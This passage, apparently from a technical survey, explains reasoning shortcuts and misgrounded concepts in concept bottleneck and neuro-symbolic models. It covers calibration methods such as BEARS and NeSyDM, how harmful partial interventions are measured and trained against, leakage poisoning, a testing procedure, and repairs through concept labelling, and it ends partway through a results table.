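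Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) and Raman and colleagues (2023), among others, have studied how concepts in CBMs go wrong. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, such studies documented individual failures without formally defining the intended meaning. Saliency maps have the same limitation, because they can show that an output responds to the wrong thing but not what the output means in general.

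### Concept labels from foundation models

Because human labels are expensive, some developers obtain concept labels from foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of text and images. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues are somewhat optimistic about this approach, because a model that has learned to match huge numbers of images with captions probably has to keep basic properties such as colour and shape apart. But they also cite Debole and colleagues (2025) and Wüst and colleagues (2025), who found that foundation models can fail to recognise some basic visual concepts. Training on these models' labels can therefore add a lot of noise.

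Such labels are also risky to test against. Suppose a foundation model recognises 90% of pedestrians and wrongly reports one in 5% of scenes without any. In 2,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a pedestrian, it labels 90 correctly and adds 95 false reports. A perfect extractor would match only 90 of those 185 reports, for an apparent recall of 49% and an F1 score of 0.63.

The opposite error is worse, because an extractor trained on those labels might copy the foundation model's mistakes, and a test against the same labels would then give it a perfect score. Marra and colleagues raise a related concern that CBMs that take their concepts from pretrained models may inherit mismatched meanings along with useful knowledge. People can detect copied mistakes only by labeling a sample themselves, including scenes that the foundation model labels as having no pedestrian.

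### Why ordinary confidence does not help

A model trained without concept labels can be fully confident in concepts it has learned wrongly. A fully confident shortcut already fits the task labels perfectly, so training does not push the model to be less certain.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, used the expected calibration error to measure how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The measure groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct, and averages the gaps, so zero is ideal. One of their tests was MNIST-Half, a task that uses sums of the digits 0 to 4, chosen so that the labels determine only the digit 0. DeepProbLog's error on this task was 0.02 for labels and 0.69 for concepts. A user who checked only the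 label confidence would not have discovered that the concept confidence was unreliable.

Training several models and comparing their concepts is more informative. If a task has no shortcuts, all models that fit the labels perfectly must agree, so disagreement between such models shows that the task has shortcuts. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may all have learned the same shortcut. For a driving scene with only a pedestrian, three concept predictions fit the label. If each model learned one of them at random, five models would all agree one time in 81. But training is biased towards simple solutions, so models may agree on a wrong one much more often.

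### An ensemble that must disagree

BEARS (short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts") trains a group of extractors to disagree. It trains them one after another, and each new extractor maximises

label fit + γ₁ × difference from the group's average concepts + γ₂ × its own uncertainty,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are weights that the developer chooses. The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The finished model averages the extractors' predictions.

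In the driving task, one extractor might report both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", while another reports both as "pedestrian". When a pedestrian steps into the road, both extractors lead to "stop". Averaging them still gives "stop", but "pedestrian" and "red light" each score 0.5. If both extractors recognise green lights correctly, "green light" keeps a confident score. The passenger sees a confident decision to stop but cannot tell whether the reason is a pedestrian or a red light.

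The table shows the calibration error for concepts. Here, an ordinary ensemble also trains several extractors to be diverse, but the term that encourages diversity does not depend on the rules.

| Concepts | Single model | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Digits, Semantic Loss | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Digits, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
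| BDD-OIA, all concepts together | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| BDD-OIA, concepts for driving on or stopping | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| BDD-OIA, concepts for turning right | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| BDD-OIA, concepts for turning left | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

A model can achieve a low calibration error by being uncertain about everything, so the table alone doesn't prove that BEARS is uncertain about the right concepts. A separate result on MNIST-Half is more convincing. BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0, the only one unaffected by shortcuts, while the other methods were overconfident about most of the affected digits.

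Uncertainty can also have an ordinary cause, such as a dark image. In principle, the individual extractors' predictions can distinguish the two cases. If each extractor is confident but they disagree, the rules probably allow several readings, whereas a dark image should make each of them unsure. The third term in the BEARS objective makes the two cases harder to tell apart, because it rewards every extractor for being uncertain.

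The method has drawbacks. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, although Marconato and colleagues found that five to ten were enough. DeepProbLog's calibration error for labels on MNIST-Half also rose from 0.02 to 0.09. When Bortolotti and colleagues later combined BEARS with a learned inference layer, the F1 score on full digit addition, which has no shortcuts, fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for labels and from 0.92 to 0.87 for digits.

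### Why separate probabilities cannot express the doubt

Using one extractor that could represent the same uncertainty would take less computation. Most neuro-symbolic predictors can't do this because, like DeepProbLog, they treat the concepts in an image as independent. The table shows the result when such a model gives each concept a probability of 0.5 to represent uncertainty between "red light only" and "pedestrian only".

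| Combination | Label | Intended doubt | Two independent scores of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | 0 | 0.25 |
| Red light only | stop | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pedestrian only | stop | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both | stop | 0 | 0.25 |

Training penalises the 25% probability on "neither", because "neither" implies "go", which is the wrong label. If the two concepts have probabilities r and p, the probability of "go" is (1 − r)(1 − p), which is zero only when r or p equals 1. A model that fits the label perfectly must therefore assign probability 1 to at least one concept, even if the data contain no evidence about which one is present.

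BEARS avoids the problem because it averages whole combinations. Each of its extractors assigns zero probability to "neither", so their average does too. But a developer must apply the rule to each extractor before averaging. Averaging the concept scores first would bring back the 25%.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove that independent probabilities can rarely express doubt between shortcuts. They can do so only when the possible readings of a scene fix some concepts and allow every combination of the others. "Red light only" and "both" qualify, since the red light is certain and the pedestrian may or may not be there, but "red light only" and "pedestrian only" do not. A model can express every possible degree of doubt only if each scene has at most two readings, which must differ in exactly one concept.

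They also tested a task with pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, where the label states whether the digits differ. A model can swap the two digits everywhere and still predict every label correctly. All 20 of their models that predicted each digit independently learned the labels, but 11 of them classified every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. With a loss that rewards assigning equal probability to all valid readings, the independent model's label accuracy fell to 51%. A model that predicted both digits jointly reached 99.7% with that loss, and its calibration error on the digits was 0.07. The joint model's calibration error was 0.45 with the ordinary loss, so a more flexible model also needs a suitable loss.

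Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) argue in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that models become certain of one valid solution because people apply neuro-symbolic methods improperly, not because of independence. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the problem tested in that paper has no shortcuts. One of its labels occurs only when both digits are 1, which identifies the 1s and, through the mixed pairs, the 0s. On this problem, the independent model classified 99.9% of the digits correctly, while the combined model classified only 69% correctly with the same loss.

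Whether independence helps therefore depends largely on the task. It is useful when the labels determine the concepts, but otherwise it prevents the model from representing its uncertainty correctly. Van Krieken and colleagues also tried a model that predicts the digits one after another. Trained with the loss that rewards uncertainty, it identified 89% of the digits correctly on the problem without shortcuts and had a calibration error of 0.10 on the problem with shortcuts.

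Marra and colleagues add that treating concepts as independent is a modelling choice, since other neuro-symbolic designs represent dependent concepts directly. Even DeepProbLog can represent them if a programmer adds a hidden variable, such as a coin toss that selects "red light only" or "pedestrian only". Published benchmark tests usually omit such variables.

### Filling in concepts step by step

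*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes a single extractor, NeSyDM, that can represent dependencies between concepts. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps, using the concepts already revealed to predict the rest. In the pedestrian scene, it might first give "red light" a probability of 0.5 and draw a value at random. It then predicts a pedestrian if it drew "absent" and no pedestrian if it drew "present", so it never predicts that both are absent.

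Within each step, the method still treats the hidden concepts as independent, so it can use existing tools for logical rules. Training rewards it for recovering the hidden concepts, predicting the right label and spreading probability over several combinations of concepts. Because the true concepts are unknown, it trains on combinations it samples itself that fit the label. To classify an image, it samples several combinations, applies the rules to each and chooses the most frequent label.

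The next table compares NeSyDM with DeepProbLog alone and with BEARS applied to DeepProbLog, in percentages over ten runs. The "even or odd" task is the addition task with 16 digit pairs. For the digit tasks, the table uses the version of NeSyDM whose uncertainty measure takes the label into account. The researchers could not compute that measure for BDD-OIA, so they used a simpler one.

| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | NeSyDM |
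|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half: label accuracy | 98.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| MNIST-Half: concept accuracy | 42.8 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| MNIST-Half: concept calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| Even or odd: label accuracy | 70.8 | 92.0 | 98.3 |
| Even or odd: concept accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| Even or odd: concept calibration error | 81.0 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA: label F1 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| BDD-OIA: concept F1 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
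| BDD-OIA: concept calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

(The calibration error on MNIST-Half probably refers to both digits of a pair at once, which would explain how it can exceed the share of wrong digits.)

NeSyDM is much better calibrated than BEARS on the digit tasks, but BEARS is slightly better on real driving images. NeSyDM also handles larger problems. In one test, the model estimated how hard each of 900 map squares was to cross, and a standard algorithm then found the easiest route. NeSyDM got 97.4% of the routes right, compared with 80.9% for the best earlier method that, like NeSyDM, sorted difficulty into a few levels.

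Neither method makes misgrounded concepts safe to use. NeSyDM got only 28% of the sums right, and BEARS only 6%, on kinds of digit pair that were missing from the MNIST-Half training data. A passenger can take the uncertainty as a reason to distrust "red light", and a developer can use it to choose which images to have labelled, but someone still has to look at the road to find out what is there.

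## Testing and training a model so that corrections help

Even a model with accurate concepts can respond badly to corrections. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists unpredictable interventions among the five main limitations of models trained with concept labels. Developers can test for this problem before release, and some training methods reduce it.

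### The intervention curve

The usual test simulates a user who never makes mistakes. Experimenters take held-out images with known concept values, replace some of the predicted concepts with the true ones, and recompute the labels. They repeat this with more concepts until all have been corrected. An intervention curve plots label accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. The test takes little compute because the extractor runs once per image and only the inference layer has to be rerun after each correction.

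Koh and colleagues plotted such curves in 2020. For the knee x-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order chosen using separate validation images, which may help explain why two corrections cut the error by about a quarter. For the birds, they corrected related concepts together, since someone who sees that a wing is black also knows that it isn't red. They picked these groups at random, so many corrections had little to do with the bird being classified, and accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several groups.

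When the researchers replaced the three-layer inference network for the knees with a single linear layer, accuracy before corrections was similar, but corrections helped less. They could not explain why. For the birds, passing probabilities instead of logits to the layer raised the label error from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections then worked better.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how much the order of corrections matters. With the 112 bird concepts, halving the label error took 43 corrections in random order, but 12 under an uncertainty rule that started with the concepts whose scores were closest to 0.5. When they corrected whole groups of concepts, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the uncertainty rule. Pooling the corrections for a batch of images, so that more uncertain images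 received more of them, also helped. The uncertainty rule is good at finding ordinary mistakes, but a misgrounded concept can have a score near 0 or 1, and the rule may then leave it until late.

Shin and colleagues tested corrections on SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs with concepts labelled by experts. Correcting those concepts raised the average error of every model whose inference layer had learned from predicted concepts, regardless of the order of correction. Even with all concepts corrected, the error stayed around 29%, while on the bird dataset it fell to 0%. Shin and colleagues suspect that the list of skin concepts is too limited and that the models had come to rely on leaked information. In their artificial data, hiding half of the relevant concepts left an error of about 13% after full correction, compared with zero when none were hidden.

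### What the curve leaves out

The 0% on the birds is partly due to how researchers prepare the data. The original attribute labels are noisy, so researchers usually give every bird of a species the values that most of its photographs have. These "true" values then identify the species almost as directly as its name would. Some black terns have white underparts, but the majority vote records their underparts as black. Shin and colleagues found that for such a bird, a correction can reduce the error only if it falsely sets the underparts to black.

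Body parts that are out of view cause a different problem. A common practice is to set a concept to 0 when the relevant part is not visible, so a black wing outside the frame becomes "not black". Shin and colleagues did this on images where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The label error rose to more than seven times its starting value. Koh and colleagues had avoided this by correcting only visible parts.

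Even with sound data, an average can hide failures. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80% after one correction, the correction may have fixed 10 labels in 100 and made no correct ones wrong, or fixed 25 and made 15 correct ones wrong.

The average can also hide the effect of the order of corrections. For the faulty driving extractor under the fixed rule, label accuracy drops from 100% to 80% if "red light" is corrected first and stays at 100% if "pedestrian" is corrected first. Both orders start and end at 100%, so comparing only those two points would miss the drop. The average goes from 100% to 90% and back to 100%, although neither order has 90% accuracy at any point.

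### Intervention harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅).

R(S) is the average loss on the label after someone replaces the concepts in S with their true values, and R(∅) is the average loss without corrections. Anything the model passes to the inference layer besides the named concepts stays unchanged. The correction is harmful if η(S) is above zero. Full harm is the value of η when S contains every concept on the list, and partial harm is its value when S leaves some out.

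If the loss is the share of wrong labels, the faulty driving extractor has a partial harm of 0.20 for correcting "red light" alone and a full harm of 0.

Verghese and colleagues use a loss that also depends on confidence. For classifiers, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. If a correction lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.80, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.223, a harm of 0.118, even though the model still outputs the right label.

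A single correction can raise the average loss without making the model worse than it was with no corrections. Suppose three corrections change the loss from 1.00 to 0.90, then to 0.95, then to 0.80. The second correction raises the loss, but the loss is still below 1.00. If no correction ever raises the loss, whatever the order, then no set of corrections can be harmful.

### A correction that enlarges the error

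Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation, describe where a model should keep its information about the label. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that corrections can cause arbitrarily large harm even when a model meets the localisation condition exactly and the sufficiency condition almost exactly.

The proof uses a small example with one named concept, C, and one relevant property, U, that is missing from the list. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The extractor gets C wrong with a small probability p. The model also has an unnamed number Z, which is 1 if U differs from the *predicted* value of C and 0 if they are equal. The inference layer works out U by comparing Z with the concept value it receives, then applies the formula for Y.

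Let b be 10, and take a case with C = 1 and U = 0, so the correct label is 1. The extractor wrongly predicts C = 0. Since U equals that prediction, Z is 0.

| | Concept value received | Z | U as worked out by the layer | Label | Distance from correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

The correction fixes C, but Z still records U relative to the old prediction, so the layer now gets U wrong. With p = 0.01, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.00. In general the harm is (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b increases. Localisation holds exactly, since C and its score each supply 1 bit of information about the label. Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits, and the shortfall approaches zero as p gets smaller. If Z had stored U directly, the correction would have removed the error.

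The harm can grow without limit only because the label's scale can. In this example, the model gets 1% of labels wrong both before and after the correction, because the correction makes small errors large but creates no new ones. The harm is also always less than 4p times the label's variance, so it is small relative to that variance when p is small. The theorem shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but it gives no estimate of the harm to expect from a real classifier.

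### Training against harmful steps

The same paper measures harm in trained models, all of them hybrid CBMs, which pass unnamed numbers to the inference layer alongside the concept scores. The researchers began with artificial data in which the label depended on five named concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones. With only five concepts to correct, they could test all 32 subsets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. When models were not trained for corrections, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state, in which the loss was higher than with no corrections. Giving the hidden concepts more influence on the label increased full harm and the share of harmful orders, but not the size of the worst partial harm.

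In these experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga's full-intervention loss removed the full harm, but some partial harm remained, since the loss places no direct constraint on states in which only some concepts have their true values. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty on each harmful step:

step penalty = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

In the earlier sequence from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, only the second step would incur a penalty, of 0.05. During training, the procedure randomly picks how many concepts to treat as already corrected, then a random order, and computes the penalty for correcting the next concept in that order. It applies the penalty to each image separately, so a gain on one image can't offset a loss on another.

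The penalty adjusts the inference layer and the unnamed numbers but not the concept extractor, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the concept predictions less accurate. On the artificial data, adding the penalty to the full-intervention loss cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The penalty alone reduced full harm less than the full-intervention loss did.

The main test used the bird photographs with each image's own labels instead of the majority vote. The researchers made 80 lists of 50 concepts each, ranging from fairly informative to very incomplete. For each list, they trained one model normally, one with the full-intervention loss, and one with that loss and the step penalty. Since 50 concepts have about 10¹⁵ subsets, they sampled 512 correction orders and used the same ones for every model.

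Average full harm was 0.0198 with ordinary training and −0.0019 with the full-intervention loss, so a complete correction helped slightly on average with that loss. However, 91.2% of the sampled orders still passed through at least one harmful state, and the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054. Adding the step penalty reduced these figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Label accuracy before corrections was similar for the three kinds of training, at 77.9%, 78.2% and 78.1%. Concept predictions became slightly less accurate with the full-intervention loss, and adding the step penalty reversed about two thirds of that decline.

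These harms are small. A rise of 0.0054 in the average loss corresponds to a drop of about 0.5% in the typical probability of the right species, for example from 0.800 to 0.796. An order counted as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point exceeded the starting loss by more than 0.00000001. When 50 corrections lower the loss by only 0.0019 in total, slight fluctuations can easily raise it above its starting value, so the 91.2% is a poor guide to how often a user would notice damage.

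But a small average doesn't rule out serious damage to individual images. The same rise of 0.0054 could occur if the probability of the right species fell by 42% on one image in a hundred and didn't change on the other 99.

It is also unclear from the results whether these models use their concepts much. A model that ignored its concepts entirely would have zero harm for every set of corrections and would never incur a step penalty. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) checks whether a model uses its concepts by entering deliberately wrong concept values as well as correct ones. If the label depends on the concepts, the wrong values should sharply reduce accuracy. The paper's own model lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model when all the values were wrong, which suggests that its labels depended more on the values a user can edit.

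The step penalty still needs testing in realistic use. Training with it uses random orders of corrections, whereas people probably start with whatever looks most wrong. Some random combinations also make no sense, such as a bird whose wings are both entirely red and entirely black, and training on them may waste effort. Verghese and colleagues suggest that such combinations could cause partial harm even with a complete list of concepts, because the layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

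### Other ways to train for corrections

An older approach, usually used for concept embedding models, is to simulate corrections during training. For each training image, every concept has a 25% chance of receiving its true value instead of the predicted one. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that concept embedding models trained without these simulated corrections stopped improving when experimenters corrected them. Independent training goes further, since the inference layer learns only from true values.

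Intervention-aware concept embedding models, or IntCEMs, go further by simulating whole sequences of corrections and learning which concept to ask about next. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used them as a baseline in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* and found that they responded to corrections better than the other existing models on ordinary test images. But training was slow, and the concept scores, which serve as the model's explanations, were less accurate than those of ordinary concept embedding models on five of six tasks. On animal photographs with 85 concepts, a random image with a given concept scored higher for it than a random image without it 84% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary models.

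Another approach is to spread each correction to related concepts. Stochastic CBMs treat the concept logits for an image as uncertain quantities that vary together, and they learn the covariance between them. When a person corrects one concept, the model updates the others with the standard formula for a multivariate normal distribution. For two concepts this is

new mean of concept 2 = old mean + (covariance / variance of concept 1) × change in concept 1.

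Suppose "black breast" and "black underparts" both have a mean logit of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. A user confirms the black breast, which sets its logit to 3. The logit for the underparts then rises to 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.5, and their probability goes from 62% to 92%. This spares the user a second correction if the underparts are black, but it introduces a new mistake if they are white, even though what she entered was true.

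Spreading a correction in this way could reduce partial harm, because fewer concepts would keep values that clash with the corrected one. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* extends the method to unnamed numbers, so that they change along with the concepts. This fixes the fault in the theorem's example, where Z stayed the same after the correction, if the model has learned how Z and the concepts depend on each other. The paper also adds the full-intervention loss. The table shows the percentage label accuracy before any corrections.

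| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with hard scores | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

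The unnamed numbers make little difference when the list of concepts is complete and a large difference when it isn't. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, the residual model exceeded 90%, more than a linear classifier could get from the true concepts alone. It also did better than the concept embedding model after only a few corrections, which is the most likely situation in practice.

As in Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiments, the full-intervention loss was essential when the model had 500 unnamed numbers. Without it, correcting concepts barely changed label accuracy. The concept scores still improved about as much as in the other versions, so the corrections were spreading to other concepts but hardly affecting the label.

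The paper's intervention curves average over randomly chosen concepts, so they don't show whether correcting concepts in some orders is harmful. No one has compared the step penalty, IntCEMs and correction spreading on the same measure of partial harm, so for now a developer choosing among them has to run that comparison on their own model.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections could be most valuable when the images differ from the training data. A radiologist may still recognise a bone spur that the extractor misses in a noisy scan. Concepts can help in such cases even without corrections. Koh and colleagues trained models on images of birds pasted onto backgrounds matched to their species, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. A standard network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the CBMs misidentified 48% to 50%.

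Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested corrections by adding random black and white dots to test images and correcting more and more concepts. For ordinary CBMs with scores between 0 and 1, accuracy was the same on clean and noisy images once every concept was correct, because the inference layer then received only zeros and ones and the noise could no longer affect it.

Concept embedding models did much worse on noisy images than on clean ones, even with every concept corrected. A correction selects a concept's "present" or "absent" vector, but the model computes both from the image, so noise can distort either one. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. The extra information that improves accuracy on familiar images causes errors on unfamiliar ones, and users can't remove it by correcting concepts.

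They also propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that sees only those corrected values, not the image. If that classifier would be right 70% of the time and the model is right 55% of the time, the user would do better to discard the image. Nobody can compute the best possible classifier exactly, so the researchers approximate it with a small network. They train this network on true concept values, replacing a random quarter of them with 0.5 to mean "unknown".

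Their proposed model, MixCEM, gives each concept a vector that is the same for every image and adds a second part computed from the image. It multiplies the second part by 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. The model therefore keeps 92% of the image-specific part when the score is 0.99 (entropy 0.08), but only 3% when the score is 0.6 (entropy 0.97). This works to the extent that unfamiliar images make the scores less certain, as they did for the noisy birds.

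MixCEM stayed near or above the minimum standard on noisy images from most of the datasets. It fell below the standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a set of celebrity faces, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels. In the animal task with an incomplete list of concepts, corrected MixCEMs were up to about 48% more accurate than concept embedding models and 41% more accurate than IntCEMs. The results were similar for blurred, shrunken and distorted images.

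Noise still greatly reduced accuracy before any corrections. On the 22-concept bird task, MixCEM's accuracy fell from 74.5% on clean images to 29.7% with 5% of pixels corrupted, while the concept embedding model's fell from 74.4% to 24.1%. Corrections also can't help if an image is so degraded that the user can't recognise the concepts either.

### A test procedure

The following tests use true concept values, so they measure the best case, in which every correction is right. Measuring the effect of people's mistakes requires a separate study. The tests apply to both fixed rules and learned layers.

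1. Reproduce the corrections that users will actually make. Enter values exactly as the interface will, including the percentiles for logits and any grouping of concepts. Use each image's own concept values instead of the majority for its class. Where a user couldn't see the relevant part of the image, leave the prediction alone.

2. Correct every concept by itself, on all test images. Include images where the prediction was already on the right side of 0.5, because changing a score of 0.6 to 1 can erase leaked information. For each concept, count the labels that the correction fixed and the labels that it broke, and report both numbers. Then test pairs. Even 112 concepts have only 6,216 pairs, and each test requires only the inference layer.

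3. Test several orders. With up to about 15 concepts, it is practical to try all subsets, of which there are 32,768. With longer lists, combine random orders with the order that people are likely to follow, such as starting with the concept that the explanation presents as the main reason. Also search for a bad order by choosing, at each step, the correction that raises the loss most. For 50 concepts this takes 1,275 evaluations. The search can miss the worst order, but it is more likely to find a dangerous one than random sampling is.

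4. Record the worst point of each order as well as the end, and look at individual images. Set a threshold for harm that would matter in use, such as a wrong label or a large drop in the probability of the right one. Count separately any correction that turns a safe label into a dangerous one, such as "stop" into "go".

5. Repeat the counts for subgroups. These should include unusual members of a class, such as the black terns with white underparts, and scenes that separate concepts which usually occur together, such as pedestrians at green signals. As in the test for missed pedestrians, it takes about 300 images without a failure to rule out a rate of 1%. With 30 images, the rate could still be almost 10%.

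6. Enter wrong values on purpose. If neither true nor false values change the label much, the absence of harm only means that corrections have little effect.

7. Run the same tests on shifted data, such as noisy or blurred images, new backgrounds, or images from another camera or hospital. For each set of corrected concepts, compare the model with a classifier that receives only those values. If the model does worse, the interface should warn users that corrections may not rescue its answer on images of that kind.

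## Repairing wrongly grounded concepts

When a concept fails these checks, developers can try to correct its meaning, or they can limit what users see and edit. The most direct repair is concept supervision, which trains the extractor on labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer.

### Labelling the concepts

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) calculates how much each batch of concept labels helps. If n combinations of concepts share a final label and people annotate ν of them, an extractor can still map that group to concepts in n^(n − ν) ways that give the correct final label. In the driving task, three kinds of scene mean "stop", so annotating them one kind at a time cuts the number of these label-optimal maps from 27 to 9, then 3, then 1.

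The order doesn't affect these numbers, but it does affect safety. The last column of the table considers the ambulance in an emergency.

| Annotated "stop" scenes | Label-optimal maps | Worst mistake still possible in the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Drives at a pedestrian |
| Pedestrian only | 9 | Drives at a pedestrian who is crossing at a red light |
| Pedestrian only, both | 3 | Stops at a red light for no reason |
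| All three | 1 | None |

If the annotators had first annotated the scenes that show only a red light, and then those that show both a pedestrian and a red light, three maps would also have remained, but one of them would classify a lone pedestrian as a red light.

Annotators can also label a single concept in every scene. Labelling only "pedestrian" leaves four maps, and all four identify pedestrians correctly. Labelling only "red light" also leaves four, but two of them miss a pedestrian who is crossing at a red light. It therefore makes sense to start with the concept whose errors could hurt someone.

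Labelling takes much more work when there are many concepts. Ruling out every shortcut requires labels in proportion to the number of concept combinations, because a flexible extractor can fit every annotated combination and still be wrong about the rest. The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept and reaches about two million in BDD-OIA. Even labelling only the combinations that occur in BDD-OIA's 16,000 training frames would take 336,000 yes-or-no judgements, or about 470 hours at five seconds each.

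Developers can reduce the number of labels they need by asking people only about the concepts the model is least sure of, which is called active learning. Marconato and colleagues report in their 2026 overview that the uncertainty from a BEARS ensemble is a better guide than an ordinary predictor's confidence. In the driving task, annotators would label "pedestrian" and "red light", about which BEARS is unsure, before "green light". The method can't find a shortcut that all the extractors in the ensemble share, so annotators should also label some dangerous scenes, however confident the model is about them.

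### Repairs that need fewer concept labels

Adding a rule requires no labels. The overview suggests giving the driving model a rule that a signal can't be red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses on green and the extractor reports the green light, it can no longer report the pedestrian as a red light. It can still make that mistake on a road without signals. Some tasks can't take extra rules. For example, the rule for adding two digits is already complete, and changing it would change the task.

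Training on several tasks works if the tasks share concepts but allow different confusions between them. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Addition alone allows the one shortcut described earlier. If the model only has to multiply, it can swap 1 and 3 and read 2 as any digit, because 2 appears only in 0 × 2. Training on both tasks leaves only the correct reading. The addition shortcut reads both 0 and 2 as 1, so it would turn 0 × 2 into 1 × 1, which gives 1 instead of 0. The table shows the F1 scores on the digits.

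| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The second task needs its own labels, and whether it removes shortcuts depends on the task and the training examples. Suppose the only training pairs are 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. Training a model to predict the sum and whether the first digit is larger still allows a shortcut in which the model reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The 2026 overview wrongly states that predicting the sum and the product removes every shortcut here, but a model that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20. Training the model to predict all three answers removes every shortcut in this example.

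Reconstruction rewards a model for rebuilding the image from its concepts. This rules out maps that merge concepts, but not maps that only swap them, and leaves 6 of the 27 maps in the driving task. If people also annotate one kind of "stop" scene, 2 remain, and annotating a second kind leaves only the correct map. But street photographs are hard to rebuild, and according to the overview, the method is impractical for images like those in BDD-OIA without extra information such as object outlines.

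Processing each digit separately removed every shortcut from digit addition when the data was complete. But if the label is only whether the sum is odd, a model that processes digits separately can still classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 without getting the label wrong. In a street photograph, software first has to find the objects, and its mistakes carry over to the concepts. Even if every object is outlined perfectly, a network that classifies each one separately could mistake a pedestrian for a red light, because the car would stop in either case.

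Prototypes need only a few labelled images. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a concept's prototype is the average of the lists for its labelled examples. The probability of a concept is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the image to the prototype. If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9, and is far from all the others, the model gives 4 a probability of 0.88. When the predicted sum is wrong, training takes these distances into account, so an image that resembles the labelled 4 is more likely to end up classified as a 4.

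The paper proves that one labelled image per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every image containing the concept. The proof assumes that all images of a concept end up closest to the same prototype. If the labelled pedestrians were all photographed by day, pedestrians at night might end up near the prototype for "red light" instead. The car would still stop for them, so training on the final labels wouldn't correct the mistake. Every concept also needs a labelled image. On the coloured-shapes task, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled image and to 0.42 when two had none.

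### How well the repairs worked

The same paper compared several repairs on the addition task with 16 digit pairs. One, entropy maximisation, rewards a model for using all concept values about equally often. Another labels every image of a 4 or a 9. In theory, these labels are enough to remove all 35 shortcuts. Once the model reads 4 correctly, 4 + 6 = 10 determines 6, and the other sums determine the remaining even digits. Reading 9 correctly determines the odd digits in the same way. The table gives F1 scores on the digits.

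| Repair | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
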